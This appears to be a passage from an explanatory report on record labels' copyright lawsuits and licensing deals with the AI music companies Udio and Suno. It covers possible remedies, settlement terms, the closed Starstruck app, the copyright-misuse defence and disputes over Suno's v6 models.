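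Suno has much more money than Udio. The maximum damages for the 61,026 recordings on the labels' proposed list were more than $9 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno asks court to block UMG and Sony from expanding copyright lawsuit* reported that Suno had just raised over $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. It could pay the ordinary minimum for all those recordings, about $46 million, and stay in business.

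Labels have sought money from a small company's backers before. After the file-sharing service Napster went bankrupt in 2002, Universal sued the media group Bertelsmann, which had lent Napster money, and got $60 million in a settlement. Sony hasn't sued any of Udio's investors.

### The order Sony wants

A court order could hurt Udio more than damages it can't pay. Sony Music Entertainment is asking for an injunction barring Udio from infringing Sony's rights in any of its recordings, including those not on the list. It wants a preliminary injunction while the case is pending and a permanent one if it wins. A preliminary injunction looks unlikely, because judges expect a plaintiff who needs urgent help to ask for it promptly, and Sony has been suing Udio since 2024.

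Even if it wins, Sony would have to meet the test from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) to get a permanent injunction. It would have to show that it faces irreparable harm, that money wouldn't be an adequate remedy, and that an order would be fair to both sides and wouldn't harm the public interest. Udio pleads that money would be adequate.

Sony has helped Udio make this argument by claiming, as proof of market harm, that companies already buy and sell licenses for AI training. If such licenses have a market price, a court can order Udio to pay it. Sony can answer that a fee wouldn't make up for artists losing control over how others use their work, or for a flood of competing songs whose effect nobody can measure. It could also point to Udio's finances, since the Second Circuit has recognized that money may be an inadequate remedy when the defendant is too close to insolvency to pay.

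Sony doesn't specifically ask the court to order the destruction of Udio's models, or even its stored recordings. The Copyright Act allows a judge to order the destruction of infringing copies and the equipment used to make them as part of a final judgment. Sony could still ask for this later, since its complaint requests any further relief the court finds proper, and federal judges can grant a winner relief it didn't request in its complaint.

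Sony would have an easier time getting the stored recordings destroyed than the models, because the recordings are plainly copies. To have the models destroyed as copies, Sony would need to show that they contain its recordings, and its evidence of memorization is thin. It could argue instead that the models are equipment for making infringing copies, but it hasn't claimed that Udio's songs infringe. An order that only banned further copying would stop Udio from training new models on Sony's music, but might let it keep selling songs made with the old ones.

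## Why did Universal and Warner license Udio while Sony sued?

Universal and Warner settled in exchange for money and a large say in what Udio does next. Sony hasn't said publicly why it didn't settle. Its chairman, Rob Stringer, says AI companies should get licenses before they launch a product, and Udio launched without any. But Udio is now getting licenses for a new product, so his principle alone doesn't rule out a settlement.

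The three labels don't divide neatly into those that license and those that sue, because Universal is doing both:

| | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled, October 2025 | Still suing |
| Warner | Settled, November 2025 | Settled, November 2025 |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

### What Udio agreed to

Udio has made six known licensing deals, most of them dated in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*.

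| Date | Partner | What the deal covers | What is public about payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2025 | Universal | Recordings and songs | A "compensatory legal settlement" plus license fees |
| November 19, 2025 | Warner | Recordings and songs | A settlement and "new revenue streams" |
| January 2026 | Merlin | Independent labels' recordings | Not disclosed |
| April 2026 | Kobalt | Songs | Songwriters to earn "significantly more" than from streaming |
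| April 2026 | Believe | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| June 10, 2026 | National Music Publishers' Association | Songs of publishers that opt in | Songs and recordings valued equally for training |

None of the partners has published a price. The word "compensatory", quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*, suggests that Udio paid Universal something for past copying, separately from the new licenses. *AI Music With Major-Label Support*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Universal's artists will earn money both when Udio trains on their music and when users generate songs with it. Universal's deal also left Udio free to sign with other labels.

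Warner Music Group (2025) described its agreement in similar terms and said the new service would use models trained on "licensed and authorized music."

Artists have to give permission before fans can use their music or voices on the new platform, and they can limit what fans do with them. It is less clear whether an artist whose label has signed can also refuse to let Udio train on the recordings.

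The publishers' association negotiated a template that each member can accept or ignore. Its president, David Israelite, stressed that songs and recordings would earn the same for training, but he didn't address pay for the songs that users generate, according to a Billboard report republished by NMPA (2026). Complete Music Update's *NMPA unveils AI licensing deals with Udio and Klay with 50/50 split* (2026) notes that recordings earn more than three times as much as songs from streaming, and that nobody outside the deals knows how Udio's payments will divide between training and other uses. Suppose Udio pays out $10, with $1 for training split equally and the other $9 split three to one in favor of recordings, roughly as in streaming. Songs would get $2.75, compared with $5 if the whole $10 were split equally.

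### A platform that songs can't leave

The companies call the new arrangement a "walled garden". Users can make songs on Udio, play them there and share them with other subscribers, but they can't download them or put them on Spotify.

Udio closed its existing service in this way on the day it announced the Universal deal. In *A New Era of Music*, Sanchez told users he hated removing the feature but said it was necessary for what Udio wanted to build. He offered subscribers 1,200 extra credits, worth $10 at Udio's 2024 prices, and another 1,000 that wouldn't expire.

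This didn't satisfy people who had been paying to make music they could take elsewhere. Newsday carried an Associated Press report of a backlash and an "apparent exodus" of paying users. Over the following weekend, Udio made a small concession and gave users 48 hours to retrieve songs they had already made.

The licensed service will be a phone app called Starstruck. Hu, in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*, describes a demonstration that Sanchez gave to Kobalt's members on April 30, 2026. Users will always have to choose a particular artist and song, and the app won't make generic music. They can then do one of four things:

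- have another participating artist's voice and style "cover" the song
- keep the lyrics and replace the music
- change the genre of the existing recording
- write new lyrics for an artist's voice to sing, within limits on topic and language

Rights holders will get a royalty each time a user creates something. They will also own the resulting recording, but US copyright doesn't protect material a machine generates without human authorship, so in some cases they may have few rights beyond those in the contract.

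Royalties depend on which artist and song the user picks. A Kobalt member asked whether Udio could also tell which other works in the training data had influenced a track. Sanchez said this was fundamentally difficult and perhaps impossible. An artist whose recordings helped train the model, but whom no user picks, will therefore earn only whatever Udio pays for training.

To keep songs inside its app, Udio plans to encrypt its streams, add inaudible watermarks and fingerprint every song so that streaming services can block copies. In July 2026 it hired the content-protection company BuyDRM to secure its streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). Paying to prevent ripping is awkward for Udio while it defends itself against a claim that it ripped Sony's music, but it has no direct bearing on whether YouTube's cipher is an access control.

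Udio and Universal had promised a launch in 2026, but news searches up to early December found no report that Starstruck has opened to the public.

Hu doubts that fans will want it, because much of the fun of a remix is posting it for others to hear. She reports that the most popular songs on Udio's existing site get about 100 plays a month, while Suno's top songs pass 200,000 on Suno alone. The closed platform may not explain the whole gap, since Suno has far more money and Udio has been neglecting the old site in favor of the app.

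### What Universal and Warner gained

Settling gave the labels more control than a trial could have. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act allows imitation of sound recordings, so even if Universal had won on every claim, Udio could have licensed other music, trained a new model and kept selling soundalikes. In the settlement, Universal got Udio to keep its users' songs off streaming services and give artists a say over imitations of their voices and styles.

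The first of these concessions protects Universal's streaming income by keeping Udio's songs off other services, where they could take a share of the royalties. In their second complaint against Suno, which PayAuthors summarizes, the labels cite a report that AI tracks made up more than half of new uploads to Deezer in July 2026.

Settling also let Universal avoid the risk of losing. Four months earlier, the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had found that training AI on books was highly transformative. And because Udio had so little money, winning might not have paid much more than settling.

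Universal has since made similar licensing deals with other companies. In May 2026 it made one with Spotify for AI covers and remixes. In September it announced another with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company that will launch a remix platform (Universal Music Group, 2026). Angelo (2026) interprets such deals as a way to turn AI companies from defendants into paying customers. That fits how Universal treated Udio, but Universal still seems willing to sue when it can't get the terms it wants. Hu reports that Michael Nash, its chief digital officer, has cited Suno's lack of interest in a walled garden as an important issue in Universal's lawsuit against the company.

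### What Sony has said, and what others infer

When Sony joined Spotify and the other major labels in a plan for AI products in 2025, Stringer called direct licensing before launch "the only appropriate way to build them", Music Business Worldwide reported. He also told investors that Sony had dealt with more than 800 companies on matters such as ethical AI products and content protection, and would share all the resulting revenue with its artists and songwriters.

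Sony has acted on this policy. In November 2025 it licensed its recordings and songs to Klay, a company building an interactive listening service around a model trained only on licensed music. Universal and Warner also signed with Klay, and all three did so before it had launched anything. Sony had also written to about 700 companies, including Udio, in May 2024 to forbid training on its music without permission, according to Dynamoi (2026), a music marketing company. Sony sent the letter a month after Udio launched, too late to warn the company about the copying behind its first models.

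So Sony isn't refusing to license AI companies in general. It's harder to say whether it would license one that trained its model before asking for permission. According to reports collected in AI Musicpreneur's *RIAA v. Suno*, all three majors were negotiating for licenses and equity stakes in both Suno and Udio. If those reports are right, Sony was at least willing to discuss terms with companies that had already launched.

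Outsiders have offered several explanations for why Sony is still in court. Music Business Worldwide thinks Sony is betting that a ruling will set the standard for the industry. A ruling against Udio would help Sony charge other AI companies for licenses, and most of them have more money than Udio. But Sony hasn't said this is its reason, and it would be taking a considerable risk, because a ruling for Udio would help those companies too.

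The disagreement could also be about price. AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc* says that settlement talks between Suno and its two remaining opponents stalled over fees and equity. The source is weak and concerns a different defendant, but the same issues could easily have come up with Udio.

When Warner settled in November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Warner Music and Udio reach settlement, following similar one by UMG Recordings* (2025) called a settlement with Sony "highly likely". A year later, Sony still hasn't settled. One reason for Sony to wait is that Udio's closed platform keeps all its songs off streaming services, including those that compete with Sony's artists, so Sony already has much of the protection Universal negotiated.

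Udio also needs rights from Sony, whose publishing business controls many songs that Universal and Warner artists have recorded. Complete Music Update points out that Udio needs rights in both the song and the recording. For example, if a Universal star recorded a song that Sony publishes, Starstruck would probably need Sony's permission before fans could remix it. Winning on fair use wouldn't remove this problem, because that defense concerns training, and a fan's remix uses the recording itself.

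### How musicians and publishers see the deals

Israelite welcomed the Udio agreement as proof that the company had "accepted that it needs permission from publishers and labels", but Udio still argues in the Sony lawsuits that it needed no permission to train. Israelite also says there is no conflict between suing "bad AI actors" and licensing good ones, which describes Universal's approach fairly well.

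In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union with 70,000 members, sued Universal and Warner over the Udio licenses, and Warner over its Suno license as well. Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026) reports that the union accuses the labels of breaking their labor agreement by failing to disclose which recordings the licenses cover and to pay the members who played on them.

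The union alleges that the two labels "received significant compensation" for the AI companies' past infringement and didn't share it with these musicians, according to the Miami Herald's *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges*. The union filed an amended complaint on July 24. Universal had promised that its artists would benefit from both the settlement and the licenses. But the union also represents session players, who may have performed on a hit without being its credited artist, and asking the credited artist to opt in doesn't give those players a choice.

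This dispute is about who gets paid, and the union could win it without showing that the licenses were a mistake. But it gives Sony a reason to be careful about any settlement of its own, since Stringer has promised to share the money "from day one".

Some rights owners, such as the publisher Round Hill Music, have said they don't intend to settle. Round Hill sued Suno in August 2026 for damages that it says could exceed $1 billion.

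### Is Sony misusing its copyrights?

In its April answer in the first lawsuit, Udio raised a defense called copyright misuse, accusing the labels of "anticompetitive activities that extend an unlawful monopoly over the production and commercialization of music." The defense stops an owner from enforcing a copyright while using it to control something the copyright doesn't cover.

The leading case is *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990). Lasercomb sold software for designing the steel cutters that shape cardboard boxes, and its standard license barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. The Fourth Circuit held that Lasercomb couldn't enforce its copyright until it had ended this misuse, even though the defendants had copied the program and had never agreed to the restriction. In *Practice Management v. American Medical Association* (1997), the Ninth Circuit found that the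 association had misused its copyright by licensing its medical billing codes to a federal agency on the condition that the agency not use a rival's codes.

The Second Circuit has said little about the defense, so a judge in New York would probably look to cases like these. Udio might not have to prove an antitrust violation, but it would need to identify something Sony did with its copyrights, such as imposing a restrictive license or agreeing with other labels on whom to license. Being a large company isn't misuse, and refusing to sell a license ordinarily isn't either. The law also generally protects companies that sue together, unless the lawsuit is a sham.

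Napster made the best-known attempt to use this defense against record labels. In 2002, a California judge let Napster seek evidence of misuse after it pointed to a license from a joint venture of several labels that restricted Napster's dealings with others. Napster went bankrupt before the court decided whether the defense succeeded.

Udio's most useful evidence might be its own settlements with Universal and Warner. The licenses in those settlements keep AI songs off streaming services, which limits competition from music that section 114(b) may allow people to make. But to use the licenses against Sony, Udio would have to show that Sony demands similar restrictions or had planned them with the other two labels. Showing that all three majors licensed Klay in the same month wouldn't be enough, because companies can make similar decisions without agreeing to do so.

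Even a successful defense might only postpone Sony's claims, because an owner can enforce its copyright again once it has stopped the misuse and the effects have worn off. The defense seems unlikely to succeed unless Udio finds an undisclosed agreement in Sony's documents. Suno has pleaded the same defense in nearly the same words.

### Can a new model make up for an old one?

Suno has gone further than Udio in replacing its models, so its dispute with Universal and Sony is a useful preview. Warner settled with Suno on November 25, 2025. Suno promised new licensed models, an opt-in for artists' voices and likenesses, and limits on downloads. It also bought the concert-listings service Songkick from Warner. Unlike Udio's users, Suno's paying subscribers can still download songs, up to a monthly cap.

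On September 9, 2026, Suno launched the new models, v6, and said it was retiring the old ones. It developed v6 with Warner, BMG and Believe. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data, with nothing from Universal or Sony. The data included licensed music and "user data". *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) criticizes Suno for not saying which catalogs it used or how much music they contained.

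Nine days later, Universal and Sony filed their second lawsuit against Suno, which also challenged v6. They call the model the fruit of a poisonous tree, according to 葉 (2026) in *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」*. They argue that v6 learned from people's use of the old models, which Suno had built by copying recordings without permission. They say that training a new model on an infringing model's output only disguises the infringement.

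Suno says the user data consists of preferences, not audio that users uploaded. Whenever someone asks for a song, Suno makes two versions and records signs of which one the person liked better.

Suno hasn't explained exactly how v6 learns from these choices, but a common method works like this. A program gives each song a numerical score and adjusts the scores until they predict what people chose:

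probability that a user prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50% if the two songs have equal scores and about 73% if A's score is one point higher. The developer then trains the music model to produce songs that score well.

A record that someone preferred song A to song B is useless for this purpose unless the program also has access to both songs. Both came from an older model. Suno's statement that it didn't use uploads doesn't rule out that it used the older models' songs, which is the labels' complaint.

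That still might not make v6 an infringing copy. If an old model's song contained none of Sony's sounds, training a new model on it wouldn't have copied any either. The labels would have a stronger argument based on the presumably rare songs that reproduced parts of their recordings.

The "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine comes from criminal law, where courts often exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search. Copyright law has no such general rule. The closest US precedent for AI is probably a 2021 settlement in which the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete models it had developed from users' photos. But the commission was enforcing consumer-protection law, and Everalbum had agreed to the order.

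The labels' argument seems stronger as a reason for a larger remedy. If they asked for Suno's profits instead of statutory damages, they could argue that its old models brought in customers, revenue and knowledge that helped it build v6. They would still have to separate those gains from the ones that came from Suno's own engineering and licensed music.

New models can't undo the earlier copying in either company's case, and a license from Warner doesn't waive Sony's claims. Replacement models trained without unauthorized copies could still prevent new claims and weaken the case for an injunction.

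Udio hasn't yet reached that point. Universal said Udio's existing product would stay available until the new service was ready, so Udio may still be charging for songs from models trained on the disputed recordings. Udio also gives users two versions of each song, as Suno does. If Udio used data on which version users chose to train Starstruck's models, Sony could make the same argument against Udio, even if all the other training music was licensed.
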